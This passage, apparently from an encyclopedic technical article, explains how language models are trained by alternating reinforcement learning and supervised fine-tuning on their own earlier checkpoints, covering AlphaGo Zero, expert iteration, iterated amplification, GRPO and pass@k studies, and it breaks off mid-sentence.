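# Training a language model on its own earlier checkpoints with alternating supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

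## What the training loop is and where it came from

In this training loop, developers improve a language model with reinforcement learning, use the improved version to write or score answers, train an earlier copy of the model on the results, and then start reinforcement learning again from that copy. The method took shape in 2017 in programs that play board games. By 2026, AI laboratories routinely used versions of it on language models after their initial training.

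### The vocabulary

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). To write an answer, the software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats, so the same question can get a different answer each time. The network's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts in small steps, store what it has learned. Developers save the weights at intervals as checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a complete working model that developers can run, test against later ones, or go back to and train differently.

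A language model is first trained to predict the next token over an enormous body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and the checkpoint at the end of it is the base model. A base model continues text, so it may respond to an exam problem by writing another problem instead of an answer. Two further kinds of training make it more useful. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) requires a source that can already produce good answers to prompts, and it raises the probability of each token in those answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) requires only a way to score answers that the model writes itself, and it makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

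The verifier is whatever checks whether the model's output is good. It can be an answer key for a maths problem or a suite of tests for a computer program. Essays have no equally clear-cut check, so developers often use a second language model as a judge.

With a verifier in hand one can measure how good a model is at a given problem. Its pass rate *p* is the chance that one sampled answer is correct. Its pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct, which for independent samples on a single problem comes to

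$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k .$$

A model with a pass rate of 5% on a problem will probably fail at its first attempt, but its chance of at least one success is about 64% in twenty attempts and above 99% in a hundred. Over a whole set of problems, two models can have the same average pass rate but differ in how many problems they solve at least once in *k* attempts. If one model always solves half of the problems and never the others, and a second solves every problem half of the time, both have an average pass rate of 50%. At large *k*, however, the first still solves only 50% of the problems, while the second solves nearly 100%. A verifier could pick out the second model's correct answers for a trainer to reinforce, but the first model produces no correct answers to the problems it fails.

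Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. Usually the teacher is large and the student is small, so the student gives up a little quality but costs much less to run. In this training loop, the teacher and student are versions of one model, usually of the same size and descended from the same base model, so distillation doesn't reduce running costs. It makes sense only if the teacher has some advantage that the student lacks, such as additional RL training, more computation per answer, or access to the solution.

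### The loop, step by step

Individual recipes differ, but the full cycle goes like this:

1. Take a starting checkpoint, either the base model itself or a version of it after a little SFT.
2. Run RL on it against a verifier, until it solves problems more reliably than before.
3. Use the improved checkpoint as a teacher. Either it writes many answers to each prompt and the verifier discards the bad ones, or it scores, token by token, text that the student has written.
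4. Go back to the base model, or to another early checkpoint, and train it on that material.
5. Start RL again from the student that results, and return to step 3.

One pass through these steps is a round. Going back to an early checkpoint in step 4 is optional, since a developer could instead keep training the latest weights. DeepMind's ReST-EM, an early version for language models, reduces steps 2 to 4 to two steps, first sampling many outputs and scoring each as right or wrong, then fine-tuning on the new dataset. Clark (2023) reported in *Import AI 353* that DeepMind fine-tuned the original base model in every round to limit overfitting to the task. Skill then passes from round to round only through the data, because the weights that produced the data are discarded.

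Production recipes use parts of the loop in various orders. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, count six rounds in the training of Meta's Llama 3 (2024). In each round, a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer) filtered several samples per prompt, the remaining samples were used for SFT, and the best models seeded the next round. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, alternated SFT and RL twice. For MAI-Thinking-1, from June 2026, Microsoft trained three specialist models with RL, merged them into one through SFT on their written reasoning, and then ran RL again on the merged model. Lambert and Timbers describe no two of the recent recipes as quite the same, and several laboratories omit parts of the loop.

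Each further round keeps the same base model, so what pretraining included or left out stays fixed. A new model generation instead starts from a newly pretrained network, which may be larger or trained on better data, and which may also learn from text the old model wrote. The claim that laboratories build reasoning models chiefly to train their successors is about generations, so evidence that gains run out after several rounds on one base model does not refute it. Nor does improvement from one generation to the next show that gains compound across rounds, since the new pretraining may have caused it.

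### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo first trained on games played by human experts, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading Go players. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (October 2017) announced a successor that had seen no human games and had become "its own teacher".

The program has two components. One is a neural network that takes a board position and returns a vector of move probabilities **p** together with a value *v*, an estimate of who will win. The other is Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores possible continuations of the game. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, set it to run 1,600 simulations for every move during training. Each simulation walks down the tree from the current position *s*, and at each step takes the move *a* with the highest sum Q(s,a) + U(s,a). Q is the average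 value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move, and

$$U(s,a) = c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where P is the probability that the network gave the move, N counts how often simulations have tried it, and *c* sets how much the search explores. The U term favours moves that the network likes and that the search has so far neglected. As visits accumulate it shrinks and Q takes over, meaning that what the search has found out by looking ahead gradually overrides the network's first impression. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it and the result flows back into the averages along the path.

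After the last simulation the visit counts give a new set of move probabilities, **π**. Training then pulls the network towards the search by minimising

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c'\lVert\theta\rVert^2 ,$$

where *z* is +1 or −1 according to who actually won the game and the last term merely keeps the weights θ small. The better network goes back into the search, the search gets stronger, and its moves become the next training target.

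The search plays better than the network alone because it checks where the network's suggested moves lead. A move can look good but lose a group of stones five moves later. The network evaluates the position once and may miss this, but simulations that play out the line will lower the move's average value. In DeepMind's final tournament, the complete program reached a rating of 5,185 Elo and the network without search reached 3,055, on a scale where a 200-point lead corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. The network was therefore still more than 2,000 points behind after 40 days of training to imitate the search. This somewhat overstates the gap during training, because the tournament allowed five seconds of search per move, against about 0.4 seconds in self-play. The search stays ahead because it uses the network, so every improvement in the network also improves the search.

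The published strength figures come from two separate runs. The shorter run lasted about three days and 4.9 million games, and its program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. The longer run used a network twice as deep and lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. Its program won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a version of the same design that began its training with human games. Master had won 60 games to 0 against top professionals online.

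Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network only to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network became the stronger player within the first day.

Silver and colleagues qualify the phrase "without human knowledge" by stating that the program had perfect knowledge of the rules of Go. It used them to work out the position after each move and to score every finished game. However odd its play became, an exact procedure that training could not change decided who had won. A new checkpoint was saved every 1,000 training steps, and it had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best checkpoint before it could generate training data. A bad update could therefore waste some computing time, but it was unlikely to spoil the next batch of data.

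### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) had independently developed the same algorithm in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and called it expert iteration, the name now in use. A fast neural network, the apprentice, plays against itself to produce a set of positions. A slow tree search, the expert, chooses a move in each one. The developers train a new apprentice to imitate those moves, then build a new expert around it. As in Go, the expert chooses better moves because it spends far more computation on each position and looks at where moves lead. The apprentice generalises from the expert's choices to positions that no search has examined.

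Anthony and colleagues point out that two quantities control how fast the apprentice can improve. The first is the performance gap between the apprentice and the expert built on it, which caps what the next apprentice can gain. The second is how much of that gap imitation closes. If imitation closes the gap completely and the new expert is no better than the new apprentice, progress stops. The same is true of a language model that learns from its own improved checkpoint.

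Their experiments in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board, show the effect of each half of the loop separately. They began with a plain search that ran 10,000 simulations per move without a network, and trained an apprentice to imitate it. After several batches of data, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against the search, so it played about as well as the search it imitated. Then they used the apprentice to guide the search, and the guided search won 97% of its games against the plain one. Consulting the network made the search about twice as slow, but the slowdown hardly matters, because doubling the number of simulations in the plain search yields a win rate of only 56%.

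Anthony and colleagues also trained one apprentice on the expert's chosen move and another on the share of simulations each move received. The two predicted the expert's move with similar accuracy, but the one trained on shares was 50 ± 13 Elo stronger. A teacher's chosen output omits how close the second choice was, which is information a student can use. A student language model can likewise learn from either the teacher's text or the teacher's probabilities for each token.

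Anthony and colleagues also reset the apprentice's weights at every iteration before training on new data, whereas AlphaGo Zero kept updating a single set of weights. Both methods worked, and Anthony and colleagues did not need a gate either.

Their program won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both ran 10,000 simulations, and 59.3% when MoHex ran 100,000. The result is limited because they had no access to MoHex 2.0, which was around 250 Elo stronger on a larger board, and tested only on a 9×9 board, smaller than those common in tournaments. But the program was still improving when training ended.

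### Iterated distillation and amplification

The day after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, proposed viewing the program as an example of a more general method that alternates two steps. Amplification calls a weak decision-maker many times inside a larger process that reaches better decisions than a single call would. Distillation then trains the weak decision-maker to reach those better decisions directly. In Go, the amplifier is tree search. For a system that answers questions, it might be a procedure that breaks a question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results.

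Christiano wanted a way to train capable systems without writing down a reward function, rather than a way to improve playing strength. Ordinary RL needs a reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that faithfully tracks what people care about. If some way of "thinking longer" made a system more capable while preserving its good intentions, one could repeat it and distil the result instead. He thought tree search would not qualify, because using it to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve those intentions.

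Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) turned the proposal into an algorithm in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person H receives a question, asks several copies of the current model X subquestions, and composes an answer from their replies. They call this combined system Amplify^H(X), and X learns to predict its answers by supervised training. At the start, X replies at random, so the person has to answer without its help. Once X can answer easy questions, the person can answer slightly harder ones by splitting them up. X then learns to answer those harder questions, and the process repeats. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) summarizes the basic version as repeatedly training a model to imitate the amplified version of itself.

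In this scheme, the teacher can answer questions that a single copy of the model cannot, because one person divides the work among many copies. This assumes that hard questions can be split into easier ones whose answers can be combined. That is certainly true of some questions. For example, finding where an item lands after 64 applications of a shuffle can be split into two questions about 32 applications. No one knows whether judging an economic policy can be split this way.

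Christiano and colleagues tested only tasks on the easy side of that line. They used five algorithmic toy tasks, including the repeated shuffle and finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person. X learned the tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the true answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while direct training needed tens of millions of example answers. These results are decent evidence that the loop can be stable while its teacher keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments provide no evidence on whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

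Unlike the game-playing programs, iterated amplification also has no outside objective, such as the final score of a Go game. OpenAI, where Christiano and colleagues did the work, wrote in its announcement that expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, while iterated amplification builds one up. A good answer is whatever the person would put together from the parts, and the next model is trained on any mistakes made in doing so.

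### What a language model has instead

One commenter on Christiano's 2017 post noted that somebody wins a simulated game of Go even when both sides play badly or at random. The training loop therefore gets information from every game, including the first. Language models have no such guarantee, because a weak model can fail a hard maths problem a thousand times, and even a perfectly reliable answer key can't then show which failure was better. Most of what people want from a language model doesn't even have an exact test.

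The most obvious substitute for search is to sample many answers and keep the best. At a pass rate of 5%, a hundred samples and a reliable verifier will produce a correct answer far more often than a single sample, which leaves a gap that distillation can close. This search is cruder than AlphaGo Zero's because each sample runs to the end without using information from the others. RL spreads a similar process over a whole training run. A model might also gain an advantage over its student by reasoning at greater length or by having access to a solution that the student does not see.

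Test suites, judging models, or the model's own assessment of its work could play the role of the rules. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* examines the last option. Self-improvement without outside feedback cannot create information that the model lacks, but language models are often better at checking answers than at producing them, and training can make a model more likely to give answers it would itself rate highly. The paper calls this "sharpening". The gain is real but limited. In *Bootstrapping Language Models* (2022), the pseudonymous writer harsimony attributed the limit to the filter. Once a model's short stories all look equally good to whoever is selecting them, selecting among them no longer improves the model.

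In Go, a search of 1,600 simulations found better moves than the network would have chosen alone, and the rules determined the winner impartially. Both held at every iteration and at any level of play. Training a language model the same way requires substitutes for the search and the rules.

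## What the reinforcement learning stage adds

On problems with checkable answers, RL produces the improved checkpoint that serves as the teacher for the rest of the loop. How much the loop can improve the model depends on whether RL enables that checkpoint to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

### One step of GRPO

The usual algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an answer will score, and then reinforces answers that beat the prediction. GRPO drops the second network and compares each answer with other answers to the same question. One step goes like this:

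1. The current model writes a group of *G* answers to a question. DeepSeek used 64, and later runs often use 8 or 16.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward *r*, here 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The trainer computes each answer's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average μ, measured in units of the group's standard deviation σ:

$$A = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

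4. The trainer adjusts the weights to make the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable, and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable.

Step 4 has a brake on it. Let ρ be a token's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. For each token the trainer maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

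where the clip function holds ρ between 1−ε and 1+ε. If the advantage is positive, this expression rises with ρ up to 1+ε and is flat from there on, so a single batch of samples stops pushing a probability up once it has grown by that factor. A separate penalty, with strength β, discourages the model from drifting away from a fixed reference model.

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. This is crude because if a correct solution includes a false start that the model later fixed, the false start also gets +1.73.

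For a group with a fraction *p* of correct answers, Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the advantages as

$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

Rare outcomes therefore get the most weight. If one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If seven succeed, each success gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65.

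If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group has cost as much computation as any other, but the model learns nothing from it about the question. A model with a true pass rate *p* produces a mixed group with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G .$$

At a pass rate of 25%, about 90% of groups of eight answers contain both correct and incorrect ones. That share falls to under 8% at a pass rate of 1%, and to 0.8% at 0.1%. Groups of 64 raise the last two shares to about 47% and 6%, but they require eight times as many samples. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes groups with no correct answers as a critical failure of this kind of training. *POPE* (2026) reports that training stalls on problems where pass@k is close to zero, even with larger batches or longer runs.

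### The ideal result

It helps to know what RL would do if it worked perfectly. Take a single question. Let π₀(o) be the probability that the starting model gives answer *o*, and π(o) the probability after training. The aim is to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_o \pi(o)\,r(o) \;-\; \beta \sum_o \pi(o)\log\frac{\pi(o)}{\pi_0(o)} .$$

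Since r(o) equals β log e^{r(o)/β}, the two sums combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_o \pi(o)\log\frac{\pi(o)}{\pi_0(o)\,e^{r(o)/\beta}} .$$

The denominators don't add up to 1 over all answers, so divide them by their total, Z = Σ π₀(o) e^{r(o)/β}. The result is a proper probability distribution,

$$\pi^*(o) = \frac{\pi_0(o)\,e^{r(o)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad\text{and then}\qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) .$$

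Z doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best π is therefore π\*, which gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

With rewards of 1 and 0, this multiplies the probability of every correct answer by e^{1/β}, leaves the wrong ones alone, and then rescales the lot. The rescaling cancels in the odds, the ratio of right to wrong:

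$$\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} .$$

If each round starts from the previous round's result, as in the iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, which resets the reference model to the latest weights, then each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^{1/β} again. With β = 0.5, the factor is e², or about 7.4. For a model with a pass rate of 1%, one round raises the odds from 1 to 99, or 0.0101, to 0.0746, which is a pass rate of 7%.

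| Pass rate at the start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 36% | 80% | 97% |
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.5% | 3.9% | 23% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The factor is the same in every round. Progress in the top row appears to speed up and then stall because pass rates change fastest in the middle of the range and slowly near 0% and 100%. In the second row, the model would appear to be failing for two or three rounds if it were tested with only a handful of samples. The bottom row stays at zero because multiplying zero by 7.4 gives zero.

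According to the formula, *n* rounds multiply the odds by e^{n/β}, the same as one round with a penalty of β/*n*. In the ideal case, then, repeating the round does nothing that a single round with a weaker penalty couldn't, and any real advantage of repetition has to come from something the formula leaves out. Ideal RL also raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so a solution that was ten times as common as another stays ten times as common, and the model doesn't forget its unusual correct solutions.

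Mroueh analyses GRPO, which uses normalised advantages in place of raw rewards, and he keeps the reference model fixed. If we ignore a small smoothing constant, the odds of success at each iteration are the reference model's odds times exp(1/(β√(p(1−p)))), where *p* is the pass rate at the previous iteration. He proves that if the pass rate settles, it settles above its starting value, unless it started at 0 or 1. He trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Its average success rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%, but it hardly improved on questions where its measured pass rate had been zero.

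This picture makes three simplifying assumptions. It treats the set of prompts as fixed, whereas trainers can add new problems or drop old ones. It also assumes exact optimisation, in which the trainer sees every possible answer with its true probability, but a real group of eight samples usually misses an answer that comes up once in a thousand tries. Finally, it treats each problem separately. In reality the model uses one set of weights for all problems, so learning to solve one may help it solve another whose pass rate was effectively zero, or may make it worse at a third. A language model gives practically every string of tokens some tiny probability, so "effectively zero" means a pass rate too small for anyone to have sampled a success.

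### The crossing curves

The way to test real RL against its starting point is to compare the two models' pass@k. If RL only makes existing successes more frequent ("sharpening"), pass@1 should rise while pass@k at large *k* stays about the same. If RL extends what the model can do, the trained model should stay ahead however many attempts the starting model gets. To estimate pass@k without much noise, researchers draw *n* answers to a problem, with *n* at least as large as *k*, count the *c* correct ones, and compute

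$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible sets of *k* answers that contain at least one success.

*DeepSeekMath* found that on GSM8K and MATH, a set of harder competition problems, RL made a 7-billion-parameter model better at reaching the right answer by majority vote but did not raise its pass@k. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this systematically in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For maths, they tested published models that others had trained with GRPO directly from base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using six benchmarks and *k* up to 128 or 1,024. The RL models led at small *k*, but the base models caught up as *k* reached the tens or hundreds, and then passed them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at *k* = 128. Yue and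 colleagues saw the same pattern in programming and in maths problems with pictures, though the starting models for those tests had already had instruction training.

They also ran RL themselves, on 2,000 competition problems with eight samples per prompt, so that they could follow one 7-billion-parameter model through training:

| GRPO steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | Held-out problems: pass@1 | Held-out problems: pass@256 |
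|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps produced most of the held-out gain in pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the held-out ones, and lowered held-out pass@256 by another 4 points. Much of the narrowing therefore seems to come from training too long on the same problems. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms on this task, three finished slightly above the base model's 69.1% on held-out pass@256 (two at 69.2% and one at 69.7%), and the other three finished about one to two points below it. So the evidence that RL models fall behind at large *k* is stronger for the published models and the long run than for short runs in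 general.

The ideal formula can't produce the fall in the table, because it raises the pass rate of every problem that has some chance of success, and so raises pass@k at every *k*. The fall also appears on the training problems, so poor generalisation doesn't fully explain it. The remaining explanation is the effects of finite samples and shared weights. RL reinforces the solutions that happen to be sampled and can make others less likely. Part of the loss comes from lower randomness in the output, but when Yue and colleagues raised the RL model's sampling temperature until its randomness matched the base model's, its pass@k was still lower at large *k*. Raising the group size from 8 to 32 increased pass@128 slightly.

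Lucky guessing by the base models is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though it could inflate scores on AIME, an American maths competition. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random picks would include the right answer about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked the models' reasoning by reading it. Among the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved, the base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 out of 25, and the RL model for 23 out of 25. On AIME, after they removed problems that the model could guess without reasoning, the counts were 5 out of 6 and 4 out of 6. These samples are small, but the curves also crossed on programming tests, which are nearly impossible to pass by luck.

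Yue and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that the base model already contains all the reasoning that the RL model uses. The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems of 2024, including all 19 that the RL model solved. On a set of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the RL model solved 20, including one that the base model did not. They also measured how probable the RL model's answers were under the base model, and found that they resembled the base model's own most typical answers. But they did this for only two problems, with 16 answers from each model. Even with more data, a high probability for each next word would show only that the text is ordinary for the base model, because a solution can combine familiar steps in a way the base model would almost never complete.

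Sharpening alone would still help the training loop considerably. Across the six algorithms, the RL models' pass@1 on held-out problems remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A loop that never learned to solve problems beyond the base model's abilities could keep improving for a long time before it closed that gap, but those abilities would limit its progress.

### Counting gains and losses problem by problem

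If a model gains solutions to ten problems and loses solutions to ten others, its average pass@256 stays the same. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore sorts problems by whether the model before RL, the model after it, both or neither finds a verified solution within a given sampling budget. Across the models evaluated, more problems were solved only before RL than only after it. The paper also reports that some RL models become less certain about the next token on average even as their final answers become more concentrated, so varied wording does not prove that the solutions vary.

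Single entries in such a count mean little. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, the problem will show up as solved in about 63% of runs of 256 samples. Two runs of the same model would therefore disagree about it nearly half of the time, and the disagreement would look like a gain or a loss. However, chance alone can't produce a large imbalance between gains and losses.

*AuXSpec* (2026) reports the most lopsided count against the view that RL only sharpens the model. In its experiment, a 27-billion-parameter model writes formal specifications of what a program should do. RL after SFT raised pass@256 from 85.7% to 96.3% on a test of about 300 problems. The RL model alone solved 33 problems, the SFT model alone solved 1, and neither solved 10. The RL model did better with 8 attempts than the SFT model did with 256. This is hard to explain by sharpening alone, at any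 number of attempts that would be practical in training. However, the gap shrank from 13.0 to 10.6 points between *k* = 128 and *k* = 256, since the RL model had little room left to improve. These curves don't show whether the SFT model would catch up at several thousand attempts. The comparison also starts after SFT, so it doesn't show that the RL model surpassed the base model.

### Longer training, agents and other starting points

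The best-known contrary evidence from 2025 is ProRL, in which Liu and colleagues trained with RL for much longer than usual. According to *AuXSpec*'s summary, prolonged RL expanded the set of solvable problems most where the starting model was weak. That fits the arithmetic above. A strong model already solves nearly everything in 256 attempts, which leaves little room for a benchmark to show improvement. A weak model has low but nonzero pass rates on many problems, and a long run has time to find the rare successes.

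More steps on the same problems can do the opposite, though. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), going from 5 to 20 passes over the training data raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%, averaged over two maths benchmarks. The paper's explanation is based on group size. A problem that yields one success in a group of eight has a pass rate of around 1/8, at which pass@256 is already almost 100%, so training on it can only make the model more reliable. Problems where all eight answers fail could raise pass@256, but they give no training signal. Nearly every update therefore comes from problems the model can already solve some of the time, and each update still makes its output slightly less varied.

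"Nearly" leaves a gap for rare successes, and over a long run they add up. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) makes this the deciding quantity: the number of groups expected to contain a success that uses the new behaviour. If the pass rate stayed at *p* over *N* groups, that number would be

$$N\,\big[1-(1-p)^G\big].$$

For a pass rate of 0.1% and groups of eight, a hundred groups would yield 0.8 successful groups on average, and ten thousand would yield about 80. In the paper's experiments, an agent in a small artificial world had to learn to switch its approach after its own failures. When the number of successful groups was below a threshold, RL strengthened the old habit. Above the threshold, the agent learned the new behaviour and applied it across different rules, because successes on every rule trained the same mechanism. The ideal formula rules out this kind of transfer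 between problems. Such transfer would explain how the same method can sharpen existing abilities in some studies and extend them in others, and it yields a prediction that a trainer can check before starting a run. So far, the result has been shown only in a toy world. An attempt to reproduce it in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 stopped before RL because the model couldn't yet play whole games reliably.

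The starting checkpoint also seems to matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL to checkpoints from the middle of pretraining and tested them on GSM8K. Direct RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32, but when the same checkpoint went through SFT first, the RL that followed only sharpened it. One possible reason is that SFT had already made most of the accessible gains in coverage. But the model in *AuXSpec* had also been through SFT and still gained a lot from RL, so a prior SFT stage doesn't by itself determine how much RL adds. Thirty-two attempts is also a modest test, since the pass@k curves reported by Yue and colleagues often crossed at higher values of k.

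The same caution applies to *KARL* (2026), a study of agents that search for information over many steps. Each of its three iterations of RL raised the best score among *k* attempts, at every *k* reported. After the third, two attempts by the trained agent beat sixteen by its base model, GLM 4.5 Air. *KARL* concludes that the agent solves problems in two attempts that the base model can't solve in sixteen. The curves are averages, so they can't establish that for any particular problem, and they end at *k* = 16. Still, the agent's advantage grew with each iteration and reached eightfold in the number of attempts, which is good evidence that the teacher keeps improving at the numbers of attempts people actually use. Yue and colleagues had suggested that RL might need interaction over many turns to take a model beyond what its base model can solve, since tools and search results give the model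 information that it didn't generate.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) measures agents' success using two settings, the number of attempts *k* and the depth of interaction *T* within each attempt. A base model that fails 64 short attempts might succeed if it could take more steps, so a test that fixes *T* can underestimate what the model can do. The study also shows that the training curve is a poor guide to coverage. Over the last 150 of 1,000 GRPO steps, the average reward showed no upward trend, yet success within 64 attempts at depth 5 rose from 0.78 to 0.81 in one category of tasks. Each batch held only two problems with eight attempts apiece, so the reward was too noisy to show a change of that size.

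### Problems with no successes at all

A model can't learn from right-or-wrong rewards on a problem it never solves, unless training on other problems happens to help. Two studies from 2026 address this by using outside information. For *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected maths problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 64 attempts. A judging model grades each new attempt from 1 to 5 by comparing it with a human-written solution that the model in training never sees. The grades differ even when every final answer is wrong, so the advantages are no longer zero. Xiang and colleagues report higher pass@1 and pass@k after this training, and a better starting point for ordinary RL than SFT or right-or-wrong rewards gave on the same data.

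*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a more direct method, which uses pass@k to find problems at the edge of the model's ability, gives targeted help from a teacher on them, and then runs RL to make the new reasoning reliable. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. This agrees with another result from Yue and colleagues, who found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the written reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model at every *k*. In both cases the new reasoning came from a teacher that already had it, so neither finding shows that RL extends a model's reach by itself. A loop in which the teacher is the model's own RL checkpoint lacks that source of new reasoning.

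## Sampling answers from a checkpoint and choosing which to keep

The simplest way to use an improved checkpoint as a teacher is to have it write answers and train an earlier copy of the model on them. If the trainer keeps every answer, the earlier copy can at best reproduce the checkpoint, so to do better the trainer has to choose among the answers.

### Why copying alone adds nothing

Take the plainest case, a model that trains on its own samples. Let π(o) be the probability that it writes answer *o*. Training on *o* moves the weights in the direction that raises log π(o) fastest, which is the gradient ∇log π(o). The model writes *o* with probability π(o), so the average push is

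$$\sum_o \pi(o)\,\nabla\log\pi(o) = \sum_o \nabla\pi(o) = \nabla\sum_o \pi(o) = \nabla 1 = 0 .$$

The first step works because ∇log π = ∇π/π, and the last because probabilities sum to 1. Training on any one answer makes that answer more likely, but on average these effects cancel. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) give this argument for a single token in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*. The same conclusion follows from an identity in Lambert's *Lecture 7*: the SFT loss equals the entropy (randomness) of the source of the text plus the KL divergence between that source and the model. When the model is its own source, the divergence is zero and the loss is already at its minimum.

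This holds for many samples drawn at temperature 1, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. A small batch shifts the model slightly at random, and over many rounds these shifts can contribute to model collapse. Sampling at any other temperature *T* changes the target, because it raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales. A *T* below 1 therefore favours tokens that were already likely. If the model prefers one token to another by 2 to 1, sampling at *T* = 0.8 changes the odds to 2^1.25, or about 2.4 to 1, and a model that fits those samples perfectly learns the new odds. After five repetitions the odds are about 8 to 1, and after ten they are over 600 to 1, so the model drifts towards its most likely answer whether or not that answer is right.

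Changing the sampling rule can also help, even without a verifier. Zhang and colleagues sampled one answer from a model for each of about 10,000 programming problems, using a shifted temperature and only the more likely tokens at each step. They removed empty answers and one-line stubs but didn't check whether any program worked. Training on these answers raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-30B-Instruct from 42.4% to 55.3% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems.

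Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that code has two kinds of position. After "if n ==" there may be only one sensible value, but many wrong tokens each keep a small probability. At the start of a function, several continuations might work. Lowering the temperature suppresses both the wrong tokens and the useful alternatives, and raising it brings both back. Training on truncated samples removes the unlikely tokens but keeps the useful alternatives, which no single temperature setting can do. When they varied only the original model's temperature, its pass@1 stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%. In a stress test, they sampled at a temperature of 2 without truncation, and about 62% of the outputs contained no usable code. Training on these outputs still raised pass@1 to 48.1%, so correct programs can't be the main source of the gain.

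The claim that "copying adds nothing" is strictly true only of plain copying. A different sampling rule can recover ability lost to stray tokens, and in this case it recovered quite a lot. But truncation doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so it keeps a false formula if the model is confident in it.

### What selection adds

Now let a verifier throw out the wrong answers. If the checkpoint gives answer *o* with probability π₀(o) and has a pass rate of *p* on the problem, the answers that remain follow the distribution

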